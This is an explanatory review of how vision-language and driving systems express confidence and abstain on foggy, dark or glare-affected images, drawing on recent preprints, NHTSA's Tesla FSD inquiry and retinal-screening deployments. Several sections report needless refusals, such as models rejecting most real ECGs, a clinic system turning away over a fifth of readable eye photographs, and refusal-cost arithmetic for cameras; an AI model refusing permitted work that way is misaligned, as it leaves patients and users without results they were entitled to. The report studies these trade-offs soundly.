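Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, compared all three signals on the same photographs. They replaced the usual severity levels of 1 to 5, which have no unit, with a visibility range in metres. Fog weakens the light coming from an object and adds grey light of its own:

I = J · t + A · (1 − t), where t = exp(−3.912 · z / V)

J is the brightness of a point without fog, I is the brightness the camera records, A is the brightness of the fog, z is the distance to the point and V is the visibility, the distance at which a black object keeps only 2% of its contrast (exp(−3.912) ≈ 0.02). For an object 13.8 m away, the median scene depth in the test, t is 0.42 at a visibility of 62.5 m, 0.03 at 15.6 m and 0.001 at 7.8 m.

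The photographs have no recorded distances, so Fauzan and Surya estimated z with a separate depth model. Nobody has checked the scale of those estimates. The formula uses only the ratio z/V, so if every depth were 20% too large, every visibility they report would also be 20% too large.

The test used 1,000 everyday photographs from the COCO collection, chosen to contain a vehicle or an outdoor object. A red box was drawn around one object after the fog was added, so that the box stayed visible. Five open models of 2 to 5 billion parameters had to choose what the box contained from four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Each model was tested at eight visibilities, halving from 250 m to 1.95 m. On a plain grey image the models scored 24% to 30%, which confirms that the question alone did not give the answer away. The table shows the results for one model, Qwen3-VL-2B.

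| Visibility | Accuracy | Token-probability confidence | Stated confidence | Chose "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear" | Chose "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added fog | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 62.5 m | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 31.3 m | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 15.6 m | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 7.8 m | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
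| 3.9 m | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| 1.95 m | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.64 |

All five models lost half their accuracy margin over chance at a visibility between 12.1 m and 15.9 m, and at 1.95 m they did no better than guessing. Four of them were confident on clear images and at 1.95 m still averaged 0.68 to 0.84 in token-probability confidence and 0.61 to 1.00 in stated confidence. Qwen3-VL-2B's token-probability confidence on a plain grey image was 0.82, almost the same as in the thickest fog. The fifth model, SmolVLM2, was underconfident on clear images (0.70 confidence at 0.85 accuracy), and its confidence fell to 0.38 as its accuracy dropped.

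For Qwen3-VL-2B, the error-detection AUROC of the token probabilities was 0.98 at a visibility of 62.5 m, 0.89 at 15.6 m and 0.53 at 1.95 m. No score could do much better at 1.95 m, because when a picture contains nothing readable, right answers are lucky guesses that no property of the model's output can separate from wrong ones. An ideal score would drop to 0.25 for every such picture, but the token probabilities stayed far above that. Among answers that Qwen3-VL-2B gave at a visibility of 15.6 m or less, in fog or in the simulated water described below, only 45% of those with a token-probability confidence of at least 0.90 were right. Chow's rule would accept all of these high-confidence answers if a refusal were counted as a tenth as bad as an error.

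### The width of the blind spot

Fauzan and Surya call the lag between losing accuracy and losing confidence a blind spot, and define its width as

W = log10(V_acc / V_aware)

V_acc is the visibility at which accuracy has fallen halfway from its clear-image value to chance. V_aware is the visibility at which a signal of doubt has moved halfway from its clear-image value to its endpoint, which is chance for a confidence score and 100% for the refusal rate. W is zero if accuracy and the signal reach their halfway points at the same visibility, and positive if the signal reaches its halfway point only in thicker fog. A W of 0.30 means the two visibilities differ by a factor of two.

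For Qwen3-VL-2B, accuracy starts at 0.99 and chance is 0.25, so the halfway point is 0.62. Accuracy falls past 0.62 between the 15.6 m and 7.8 m levels, and interpolation puts V_acc at 12.4 m. The halfway point for token-probability confidence is 0.625, but confidence never fell below 0.80. V_aware must therefore be below 1.95 m, the end of the test, and W is at least log10(12.4 / 1.95), or 0.80. The fog would have to be more than six times thicker than the fog that halved the model's accuracy margin over chance before its confidence fell to the halfway point.

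The same calculation for "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" gives a halfway point near 14 m and a W of −0.06, so this model began to refuse slightly before its accuracy dropped. Errors in the depth scale cancel out of W because it compares two visibilities from the same test.

W describes averages, and a signal can rank individual pictures well even when its average hardly changes, as the AUROC of 0.89 at 15.6 m shows. The lower bounds also depend on where the test stops. Fauzan and Surya ran a second version with simulated clear water, which absorbs red light much faster than blue. The accuracy margin there halved at a visibility of 20.5 to 38.6 m in the clearest colour channel, so stopping at the same 1.95 m automatically produces a larger lower bound. They warn against comparing the bounds from the two versions.

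### How the wording of the option changes abstention

Replacing "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" with "I don't know" cut Qwen3-VL-2B's refusals at 7.8 m from 85% to 53%. In the simulated water, this model never chose "I don't know" more than 30% of the time, even when it was only guessing. The change affected InternVL3.5-2B less and Gemma-4-E2B hardly at all. SmolVLM2 overused the longer wording, choosing it on 96% of the clear photographs, 85% of which it could identify. Fauzan and Surya tried only two wordings, so others may work better or worse.

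Wording mattered much less for stated confidence. With an added instruction to give a low number if the image was too unclear to be sure, Qwen3-VL-2B still averaged 0.96 at 1.95 m, where its accuracy was 0.22.

Fauzan and Surya also asked two yes-or-no questions about each boxed object, one using the right name and one using a wrong name, such as "bus" for a car. At 7.8 m the four confident models chose "I cannot tell" on at most 10% of these questions, compared with 85% to 97% of the four-option ones. In the thickest fog, the three models with published breakdowns answered "No" nearly every time, with an average confidence of 0.92 to 1.00. They therefore got almost every question with a wrong name right, but almost every question with the right name wrong. Fauzan and Surya favour the reading that "No" here means that the model finds no such object in view. But a person who asked whether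 the shape in the fog was a bus would still take "No" to mean that it was not a bus.

### Why the standard fog test missed the problem

Fauzan and Surya compared their scale with ImageNet-C by finding, for each photograph, the visibility that gives the same contrast as each severity of ImageNet-C fog. Severities 1 to 5 corresponded to median visibilities of 110, 82, 67, 65 and 55 m, all well above the 12 to 16 m at which the models failed. Accuracy at every severity stayed within five points of accuracy on clean images, so all five models would have appeared robust to fog on a benchmark built on those severities.

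The conversion from severity to equivalent visibility is rough. Fauzan and Surya replaced the contrast measure they had chosen before the study because its results did not fall steadily with severity. ImageNet-C also applies haze without regard to distance, and the equivalent visibility at a single severity varied six- to eightfold between photographs. But the accuracy figures do not depend on the conversion. Corruptions severe enough to expose the weaknesses of older classifiers are too mild to show where these newer models fail.

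The study is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it covers one sample of 1,000 photographs, small models and artificial fog. It tested two of the five models on only the first 600 or 400 photographs for lack of time. It has no human comparison, so it does not show at what visibility people would fail on these questions, or whether they would refuse to answer at the right moment.

### Stated confidence that hardly moves

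Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, compared stated confidence with token-probability confidence on images with phone-camera faults. The test used 100 food photographs, each with four possible names. Each photograph appeared in a clean version and under each of six faults at three strengths: JPEG compression, motion blur, low light, glare, tilt and loss of resolution. Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence was between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. The table shows how well each kind of confidence separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

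| Condition | Wrong answers per 100 | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Strong motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Strong loss of resolution | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Moderate low light | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Strong glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe low light | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

With about 100 pictures per condition, 99% accuracy means one wrong answer, so the AUROC depends only on where that answer falls in the ranking. Ferdous singles out four conditions as statistically robust because the two signals' confidence intervals do not overlap, but at least three of these conditions have 99% accuracy. The rows with seven or eight errors are better evidence, and their intervals do not overlap either, so the gap between the two signals in this model is probably real.

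In a small trial with five pictures and three prompts, even the best prompt got the other model, SmolVLM, to state its confidence as a readable number only once. SmolVLM's token probabilities did better than chance in every condition, but in several conditions the interval was too wide to rule out guessing.

Both confidence signals failed under severe low light, which cut brightness to 15% and added noise. Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy dropped from 0.99 to 0.22, no better than guessing, while its stated confidence fell by only 0.03 and its token-probability confidence by 0.06. As in the thickest fog, a low AUROC is unavoidable at that accuracy, so the problem is that confidence stayed high. SmolVLM failed more clearly at ranking, because it still answered 42% of the darkened pictures correctly but its token probabilities scored an AUROC of only 0.54. Temperature scaling fitted on clean pictures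 made Qwen2-VL-2B's calibration worse on the darkened ones, because the fitted temperature of 0.5 raises a constant confidence of 0.87 to about 0.98, when accuracy was 0.22.

A later preprint, *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026), casts some doubt on the size of this drop. Ferdous tested the same model, again on 100 photographs from the same food collection with the same brightness settings, and got 0.60 under severe low light instead of 0.22. The later test accepts a bare dish name even if the model ignores the requested format, which might explain part of the difference, although wrongly formatted replies did not hurt the earlier score on clean pictures. Some detail of the set-up evidently matters a great deal, so 0.22 is a weak basis for predicting how this model performs in a dark room.

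### Proprietary models

Larger models are also overconfident on degraded images. *Know What You do Not Know* asked GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus about photographs with noise, defocus blur or JPEG compression at five strengths. It used open questions and checked every answer by hand, so the sets were small, with 36 easy questions, 29 hard ones and 13 counting tasks. On the easy questions, every model's average stated confidence was above its accuracy at every strength of every corruption. On the hard ones, the gap between confidence and accuracy widened as the images got worse, and calibration error rose for all three models.

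Even unprompted, these models sometimes refused to answer questions about heavily damaged pictures. The study excluded refusals from both accuracy and confidence, so its figures cover only the questions the models answered. GPT-4 Vision refused blurred pictures much more often than the other two models and had the lowest calibration error on them, which is consistent with refusals removing likely errors. On noisy pictures, however, all three refused at similar rates and their calibration error still differed. Eight of Gemini's refusals came from its content filter, which probably misclassified distorted pictures as explicit.

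All three models date from 2023 or early 2024, so the results are historical. None of the studies in this section tests a flagship model released in 2026. The most recent proprietary systems tested are Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4o-mini.

### Answers that do not depend on the image

A model can also give a plausible answer without using the picture. DriveBench, published in 2025, tested twelve vision-language models on driving questions with clean images, corrupted images and no images. According to Fauzan and Surya's summary, the models often answered from general knowledge or cues in the text, especially when the image was corrupted or missing. Accuracy on such questions can therefore stay fairly high even when a model does not use the image, and a test that reports only accuracy will not reveal this.

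Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, asked four open models to assign mammograms to BI-RADS categories, the standard scale from 0 to 6 that guides whether a patient returns for routine screening or has a biopsy. They then repeated the questions with a grey image, an unrelated photograph or no image in place of the mammogram, always offering "None of the above" as an answer. The models' stated confidence stayed around 90 to 100 whichever answer they chose. The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose "None of the above".

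| Model | Training | Real mammogram | Evidence removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | medical | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Lingshu-7B | medical | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | general | 62.8% | 91.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | general | 13.7% | 91.0% |

The two medically trained models were the least likely to decline, and MedGemma-4B assigned a category to every image, including the grey one. Four models are too few to show that medical training caused this.

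InternVL3-8B responded most clearly to the missing evidence. Qwen2-VL-7B looks nearly as good in the last column, but it also declined 63% of real mammograms, so much of its abstention has little to do with the image. Most of those refusals still avoided a wrong answer, since the model assigned the right category to only 2.9% of real mammograms. No model did as well as always choosing the most common category, which would have been right 59.4% of the time. "None of the above" also differs from "I cannot tell" because it means that every listed category is wrong, which is false for a real mammogram that the model cannot interpret.

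Conflicting evidence produces similar errors. Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026), in *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, gave ten models a video, a sound recording and a text that all presented the same thing, such as a dog barking, then swapped one, two or all three for something else. When all three conflicted, human annotators judged that about 98% of the questions called for abstention. The models capable of abstaining agreed with the annotators on 33% to 82% of these questions, while VideoLLaMA2 and Phi-4 almost never abstained. Confidence remained at about 60% to 100%. When only two sources had changed, the annotators found that the remaining one was usually enough to answer the question, but the models abstained too often.

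### Whether larger models do better

Ferdous tested the effect of model size using Qwen2-VL models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. The 7B model ran with each weight stored in 4 bits instead of 16, so that it would fit on a modest graphics card. The 2B model ran in both 4-bit and 16-bit form.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, token probabilities | AUROC, stated confidence | Replies with a readable stated confidence |
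|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, full precision | 0.904 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 99% |
| 2B, 4-bit | 0.888 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 64% |
| 7B, 4-bit | 0.935 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 100% |

Ferdous emphasises that token-probability AUROC rose from 0.80 for the 4-bit 2B model to 0.98 for the 4-bit 7B model, a comparison that isolates the effect of size. But most of that gap arose because 4-bit quantisation made the 2B model worse. The 7B model scored only 0.03 higher than the 2B model at full precision. Stated confidence remained unreliable at both sizes.

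The larger model's advantage was clearer when Ferdous set a threshold so that the model answered 90% of clean pictures, then kept that threshold for degraded ones. Under strong glare, the 4-bit 2B model answered 65% of the pictures and got 18% of those wrong, while the 7B model answered 44% and made no mistakes. Under severe low light, the 7B model answered 39 of 100 pictures, all correctly, although its true error rate could still be up to about 7%. With no threshold, it identified 80% of these dark pictures, so the threshold discarded 41 correct answers per 100 pictures.

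Fauzan and Surya found a different pattern in Qwen3-VL, where stated confidence was the signal that improved from the 2B to the 4B model. The 4B model's stated confidence fell from 0.95 on clear images to 0.61 in the thickest fog, while its token-probability confidence stayed at 0.84. This does not strictly contradict Ferdous's result, because the two studies used different model families, kinds of damage and measures. Ferdous reports how well scores rank answers, while Fauzan and Surya report how far the average score falls, and a model could improve on one measure but not the other. Still, a developer cannot tell in advance from these studies which signal will be more useful in a larger model.

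Wang and Nalisnick (2025) tested a wider range of model sizes in *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*. They asked models to sort photographs into the ten CIFAR-10 classes, invited them to reject anything else, and mixed in pictures of other things. Qwen 2.5 rejected 78% of the outside pictures at 3 billion parameters, 97% at 7 billion and 99% at 72 billion. On noisy photographs, larger and newer models also declined more often without being invited to, while older and smaller ones guessed.

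The trend did not hold for specialised images. Wang and Nalisnick asked the models to classify electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heartbeat) as normal or abnormal and to reject random line drawings mixed in with them. Qwen 2.5 72B and GPT-4o-mini rejected every random drawing, but their reported precision implies that they also rejected about 760 and 890 of the 1,000 real ECGs, respectively. Qwen 2.5 7B rejected about 50 of the real ECGs. Letting the models refuse hardly raised their accuracy on photographs of galaxies that human volunteers had disagreed about, because they did not refuse the ambiguous ones. Wang and Nalisnick attributed this to a lack of specialist knowledge, which greater model size had not supplied.

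### What the remedies cost in needless refusals

The simplest remedy is a sentence in the prompt that permits refusal. On ImageNet photographs with added noise, Wang and Nalisnick found that this sentence made the remaining answers much more accurate, and it had almost no effect on ordinary pictures. In the CIFAR-10 test, Qwen 2.5 72B needlessly rejected about 30 of 1,800 valid photographs. The fog results suggest that needless refusals are more common when images are partly readable. At a visibility of 31.3 m, Qwen3-VL-4B was wrong on 7% of the pictures but refused 26% when offered the option, so it refused at least 19% of the pictures despite having identified them correctly without the option. At 15.6 m, that share was at least 38%.

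Needless refusal is harder to define when the model lacks the skill for the task. A model that cannot read ECGs is right to decline to interpret a genuine one, though Wang and Nalisnick score this as an error. Refusing is more honest than guessing, even though neither gives the user a reliable diagnosis.

Asking a model to reason step by step does not reliably make it more cautious. Al Nazi and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning brought most models' abstention closer to human judgement but raised their confidence, including on wrong answers. Gemini 2.0's accuracy rose from 90% to 96% when all its sources agreed, but its rate of appropriate abstention fell from 81% to 51% when all of them conflicted.

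In *Reading Between the Lines*, Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025) tested methods that go further than prompting. They used questions about text in images, where a model might read a 50 mph sign as 60 mph. One method used probes, which are small classifiers that predict whether an answer is right from the model's internal activations as it answers. Yao and colleagues trained one probe for each layer of the model and took a vote among the five best. They also trained a second copy of the model to judge answers, and tested R-Tuning, which retrains the model to add "I am sure" to its right answers and "I am unsure" to its wrong ones.

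The table shows each method's outcomes, calculated from the reported abstention scores, for 100 questions from OCRBench v2, a large test of reading, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Partly correct answers receive partial credit, and one row adds up to 99 because of rounding.

| Method | Answered, right | Answered, wrong | Refused needlessly | Refused rightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to say "I don't know" | 42 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
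| Stated confidence with a threshold | 16 | 13 | 28 | 43 |
| Token probabilities with a threshold | 17 | 6 | 27 | 49 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 14 | 2 | 30 | 54 |
| R-Tuning | 38 | 26 | 6 | 30 |
| Trained judge | 31 | 10 | 13 | 46 |
| Probes on internal activations | 32 | 9 | 12 | 47 |

Allowing the model to refuse had no effect, because it never did. This seems to conflict with Wang and Nalisnick's finding that the 7B version of Qwen 2.5 did decline noisy photographs when allowed to. The results may differ because noise makes a whole picture look unclear, whereas models often misread digits in pictures that otherwise look fine. The wording also differed, and the fog study found that wording alone can change the refusal rate by a third.

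Token probabilities kept errors low but produced more needless refusals (27) than right answers (17). Sampling five answers and comparing them was stricter still, and it multiplies the computation. Of the methods that refused at all, R-Tuning refused least and gave the most right answers, but it also gave 26 wrong ones. If each wrong answer cancels a right one, R-Tuning scores 12 and the probes 23. R-Tuning was also unstable. Yao and colleagues ran it on six combinations of model and dataset, and in three of them the system gave more wrong answers than right ones.

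The probes need labelled examples of the model's right and wrong answers, and access to its internals, which rules out proprietary models offered only through an interface. They also generalize poorly. Probes trained on a smaller dataset of charts, maps and web pages were right about whether to answer or abstain on 76% of new questions of that kind, but on only 54% of questions from the other three datasets, compared with 68% for agreement among samples. Training on the larger and more varied OCRBench v2 raised the probes' accuracy on unfamiliar datasets to 67%, slightly better than sampling for that model, though sampling remained slightly better with Gemma3-12B.

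Yao and colleagues found the strongest signals in the model's middle layers and weaker ones near the output, which may help explain why the probes beat the token probabilities. They add that later training to follow instructions may degrade the final layers.

Ferdous, and separately Fauzan and Surya, suggest a separate check on image quality or visibility that refuses a picture before the model receives it. Neither paper tests one. Like a stand-alone novelty filter, such a check cannot identify which damaged pictures the model would still get right. In the fog results for Qwen3-VL-2B, refusing every picture at a visibility of 15.6 m or below would have stopped the guesses in thick fog, but it would also have refused the pictures at 15.6 m, 74% of which the model could identify. Lowering the limit to 7.8 m would let those pictures through, with a 26% error rate and a stated confidence of 0.93.

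## What failures to abstain mean for deployment

When a model abstains, a person or another system has to handle the image, so abstaining is only as useful as what they can do in the time left. If an eye photograph is too dark to read, a specialist can examine the eye itself a few weeks later. A driver who gets a warning in fog has only seconds to react, and the fog obscures the driver's view too.

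### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a camera-only driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added what the US road-safety regulator calls a degradation detection system, which should recognise when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. This is an abstention rule like those for classifiers, except that when the system abstains, the driver has to take over a moving car.

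The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation on 17 October 2024. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD engaged had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash involved an injury. On 18 March 2026 NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, a more serious stage. By then it had identified nine crashes and had six more recent incidents to examine. It had also focused the case on the degradation detection system. The investigation covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2,410,002.

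NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency had reviewed, FSD did not detect common road conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, where FSD either missed the poor visibility or warned too late for the driver to react. In each of these additional crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, so the object detector and the check meant to warn of poor visibility failed at the same time.

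NHTSA studied cars that crashed, so its evidence can't show how often the system warned drivers properly. The count of nine may also be too low, because Tesla said gaps in its data and labelling kept it from identifying crashes consistently.

Tesla began work on an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, so it would presumably have changed nothing in the other six. NHTSA's concern extends to the updated system, and in March 2026 the agency still did not know which vehicles had the update. Tesla claimed to investors in April 2025 that a "direct photon-counting" technique eliminates the degradation caused by glare, and NHTSA has asked for the tests behind that claim.

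The most detailed public questions are in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July. The letter contains no findings, but several of the questions rest on facts the agency already had. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA asked why and whether anyone had tested the effect on drivers. The agency also wrote that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that they were responsible for stepping in. It listed public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, including one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asked whether each was accurate.

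In the letter, NHTSA asked how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages. It also asked for the confidence value that triggers each alert. It defined a relevant crash as one with FSD engaged at any time from 15 seconds before the impact, so a crash still counts if the system switched itself off just before it.

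Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 questions, including those on alert thresholds, false alarms and the individual crashes. None of these documents announces a defect finding or a recall. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as still under way. An engineering analysis is often the last step before a recall, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

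### Operating limits and the safe stop

A driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it should work, such as dry motorways in daylight with at least 200 m of visibility. Detecting from inside a moving car that one of these conditions no longer holds is harder than writing them down.

What happens when a driving system reaches its limit depends on its level of automation, as defined by the engineering body SAE International. At Level 2, which includes FSD, the driver must watch the road throughout and step in without waiting for a request. At Level 3, the system watches the road and the driver takes over on request. A Level 4 system must reach a safe state, called a minimal risk condition, without human help, usually by slowing down and stopping out of traffic.

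A warning from a Level 2 system is formally a backup, because the driver should already be watching, but in practice people watch less closely when a system usually works. Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Tesla that a new function could encourage drowsy drivers to use FSD and to rely on it too much.

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the driver takes 2.5 seconds to look up, understand the scene and brake, and the car then slows by 6 m/s every second. It covers 75 m before the brakes act and another 75 m before it stops, so the driver needs a warning roughly 150 m before the obstacle. A warning one second before the obstacle leaves 30 m. With 100 m of visibility, the same driver could stop in time from about 82 km/h, and with 50 m from about 49 km/h.

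The vision-language models that failed in fog at 12 to 16 m of visibility were looking at objects only about 14 m away. A car on a motorway must recognise things ten times farther off, so it has to slow down or hand over control while its cameras can still see nearby objects clearly. A rule that abstained only when the current frame had become unreadable would act far too late.

Stopping can also be dangerous, since another vehicle may hit a car that stops in its lane in thick fog. Pulling onto the shoulder requires some view of it. Slowing down early is usually the better first response because it shortens the stopping distance and gives the driver more time. The car can then stop completely from a low speed as a last resort.

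A vehicle that nobody inside can drive needs a fallback that works without them. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. They have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, and NHTSA has opened an audit of how Tesla certified them against federal safety standards. The audit does not concern fog or glare, but warning the passenger would not help with either.

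Even a short refusal leaves a gap that the system has to fill with something. Ahmari, Hemmati and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Gated Vision-Only Heading Alignment for UAV–UGV Cooperative Systems*, studied a drone that lines itself up with a ground vehicle by camera. Their gate withholds a new heading when the vehicle looks too small in the image or when recent predictions jump about. The simplest fallback is to keep repeating the last accepted heading, u. They compared this with a cautious blend of the old command and the new prediction θ:

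u_new = (1 − α) · u_old + α · θ

If the ground vehicle turns by 2 degrees per step and the gate stays shut for 30 steps, the frozen command ends up 60 degrees out of date. During the same turn, the blended command with α = 0.2 lags by at most 8 degrees if the predictions are correct. A single prediction 90 degrees off would move it by only 18 degrees, but if the predictions stay wrong in the same direction, the blend gradually follows them.

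Ahmari and colleagues found that freezing could produce severe errors when the gate rarely opened, and that blending substantially improved the commands under the same gate decisions. They disturbed the vehicle's measured position and size in the image instead of flying in fog, so the result supports the general point about fallbacks more than any particular setting for bad weather.

### What needless refusals cost

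A camera running at 10 frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour. If a check wrongly rejects 1% of good frames, it will reject 360 in an hour of clear driving, an average of one every ten seconds.

The share of needless refusals grows as unreadable frames become rarer. Suppose 1% of frames are unreadable and the check catches 95% of them. In an hour it refuses 342 unreadable frames and 356 good ones, so about half its refusals are needless. If only 0.1% of frames are unreadable, it refuses 34 of them and 360 good ones, and more than nine in ten refusals are needless. Chow's rule, which sets the threshold from the harm done by errors and refusals, treats each image separately. It doesn't account for the possibility that repeated false alarms will lead a driver to stop responding to any alarm.

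This puts pressure on developers to make the check less sensitive. In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla about every change since April 2023 that reduced false detections of poor visibility and the braking they caused. It also asks for counts of correct and false detections, and for any loss in the ability to detect real hazards. Tesla may have had good reasons for such changes, since needless braking can also cause a crash.

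Acting only after several refusals in a row probably prevents fewer mistakes than it would if errors on successive frames were independent. With independent errors, a 1% error rate would produce three errors in a row about once in a million frames, or once in 28 hours of driving at 10 frames per second. But between frames a car at 30 m/s moves only 3 m, the sun, the dirt on the lens and the vehicle ahead hardly change, and the same network processes every image, so whatever caused an error in one frame will probably cause it in the next.

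Suppose each needless refusal has a 90% chance of being followed by another. The 360 refusals now occur in about 36 runs averaging ten frames. About 29 of these runs last at least three frames, so the three-in-a-row rule produces about 29 false alarms an hour instead of one every 28 hours.

Because of the same dependence, error rates per frame hide missed hazards. If a check missed 10% of unreadable frames at random, it would miss ten in a row only once in ten billion tries. But if the missed 10% are all frames with low sun on a dusty windscreen, because its training data had none, it will miss every frame until the light changes. A developer who reports error rates per frame should therefore also report how many whole stretches of fog or glare the check missed, and how many false alarms it raised per hour.

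### Eye photographs that a machine declines to grade

A study in Thailand showed that refusals can cause problems even in medicine, where there is usually time to take another picture or send the patient to someone else. Google had developed a system that grades photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed its use and interviewed nurses in eleven clinics. Before the clinics had the system, a nurse made a first assessment of each photograph and sent it to an ophthalmologist, whose answer could take weeks.

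The system rejected more than a fifth of the photographs as ungradable. Its developers had set a high standard of image quality to keep it from guessing, but nurses often took the photographs in rooms that they could not darken properly. Nurses had to do extra work to try to get a better picture after each rejection. Patients whose photographs failed had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, which was hard for people without a car or paid leave. Some nurses thought they could read the rejected photographs themselves, and when they saw no sign of disease, the trip seemed pointless to them.

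The model might have made errors on those photographs, so rejecting them may have been the right decision and still a poor outcome for the clinic. When a nurse could read the picture, she was the natural person to take over, but the procedure sent the patient away. Nurses varied in how well they could assess such photographs, though, so letting them overrule every rejection would also have been risky. Retaking a photograph helps only if the conditions change, because a second picture taken in the same bright room, with the same small pupil, is likely to fail for the same reason as the first.

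A system can have a lower refusal rate when staff and equipment suit it. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR to detect more than mild diabetic retinopathy in primary care without a specialist reading the images. According to the FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN180001)*, staff choose two photographs of each eye, and the software reports on image quality as well as disease. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* lists three possible results: disease detected, disease not detected and insufficient quality.

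In its main trial, IDx-DR gave a diagnosis for 819 of the 852 participants for whom expert readers had one, and none for the other 33 (4%), according to University of Iowa (2018). Among the 819, the device detected the disease in 173 of the 198 people who had it (87%) and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 who did not (90%). *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that the minimums set before the trial were 85% for the first rate and 82.5% for the second.

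Both calculations exclude the 33 refusals. If all 33 people had the disease and nobody followed them up, the device would have found 173 of 231 cases, or 75%. If the clinic had referred all of them, it would have missed only the original 25. The safety of the refusals therefore depends on whether patients reach the next appointment. The accuracy figures do not measure this, and it was the weak point in Thailand.

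The Thai rate of about 21% and the trial's 4% are not directly comparable, because the Thai rate is a share of photographs and the trial's is a share of people, whose pictures operators could retake. The rate per patient also depends on how failures cluster. If an examination needed four photographs and each had an independent 5% chance of failing, 19% of patients would get no result. If the failures came entirely from the patient's eyes, so that all four photographs failed or none did, the rate would be 5%.

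Later devices still report a refusal as a separate result. AEYE-DS, which the FDA cleared in 2022 for the same disease, also returns "insufficient quality", according to Innolitics' *K221183* (2022). Newer models still need such a check, since MedGemma-4B assigned a diagnostic category even to a plain grey image.

### What people do with a displayed confidence score

A system can show its confidence and leave the decision to a person instead of refusing to answer. Few studies have tested this approach on degraded pictures. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (2023), Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers had 135 online workers classify photographs distorted with phase noise into 16 categories. Each person classified 192 pictures, first alone and then after advice from a classifier, and learned the right answer after each one.

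Each participant worked with one of three versions of VGG-19. Classifier A had no training on noisy images and was less accurate than people, B had a little and was about as accurate, and C had much more and was more accurate. Half the participants saw only the classifier's top answer. The others saw all the likely answers in shades of green, darker for higher confidence. The table shows how the confidence display changed the odds of a correct final answer and the odds that a person abandoned their first answer.

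| Classifier | Odds of a correct final answer | Odds of switching |
|---|---|---|
| A, worse than people | 23% lower | 56% higher |
| B, similar to people | no significant change | 41% higher |
| C, better than people | 14% higher | 30% lower |

If people without the display were right 70% of the time, these changes would put them at about 64% with classifier A and 73% with classifier C. The effects are modest, and even with classifier A, people did better on average after advice than before. The pattern is still bad for safety, because the display made people change their answers more often when the advice was poor and less often when it was good.

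Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that calibration explains this. Classifier A had the largest calibration error, so its dark green squares often marked wrong answers. Any network that meets fog or noise absent from its training is in a similar position, so displayed confidence could mislead people most when they most need a warning. But the experiment changed accuracy and calibration together, so it cannot show which mattered.

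The study's design weakens the evidence further. The display also showed several possible answers instead of one, so some of the extra switching may have come from seeing alternatives. Each group had only 20 to 24 people, and the analysis as described adjusts for the noise level but not for differences between individuals. Classifiers in 2026 are also far stronger than VGG-19.

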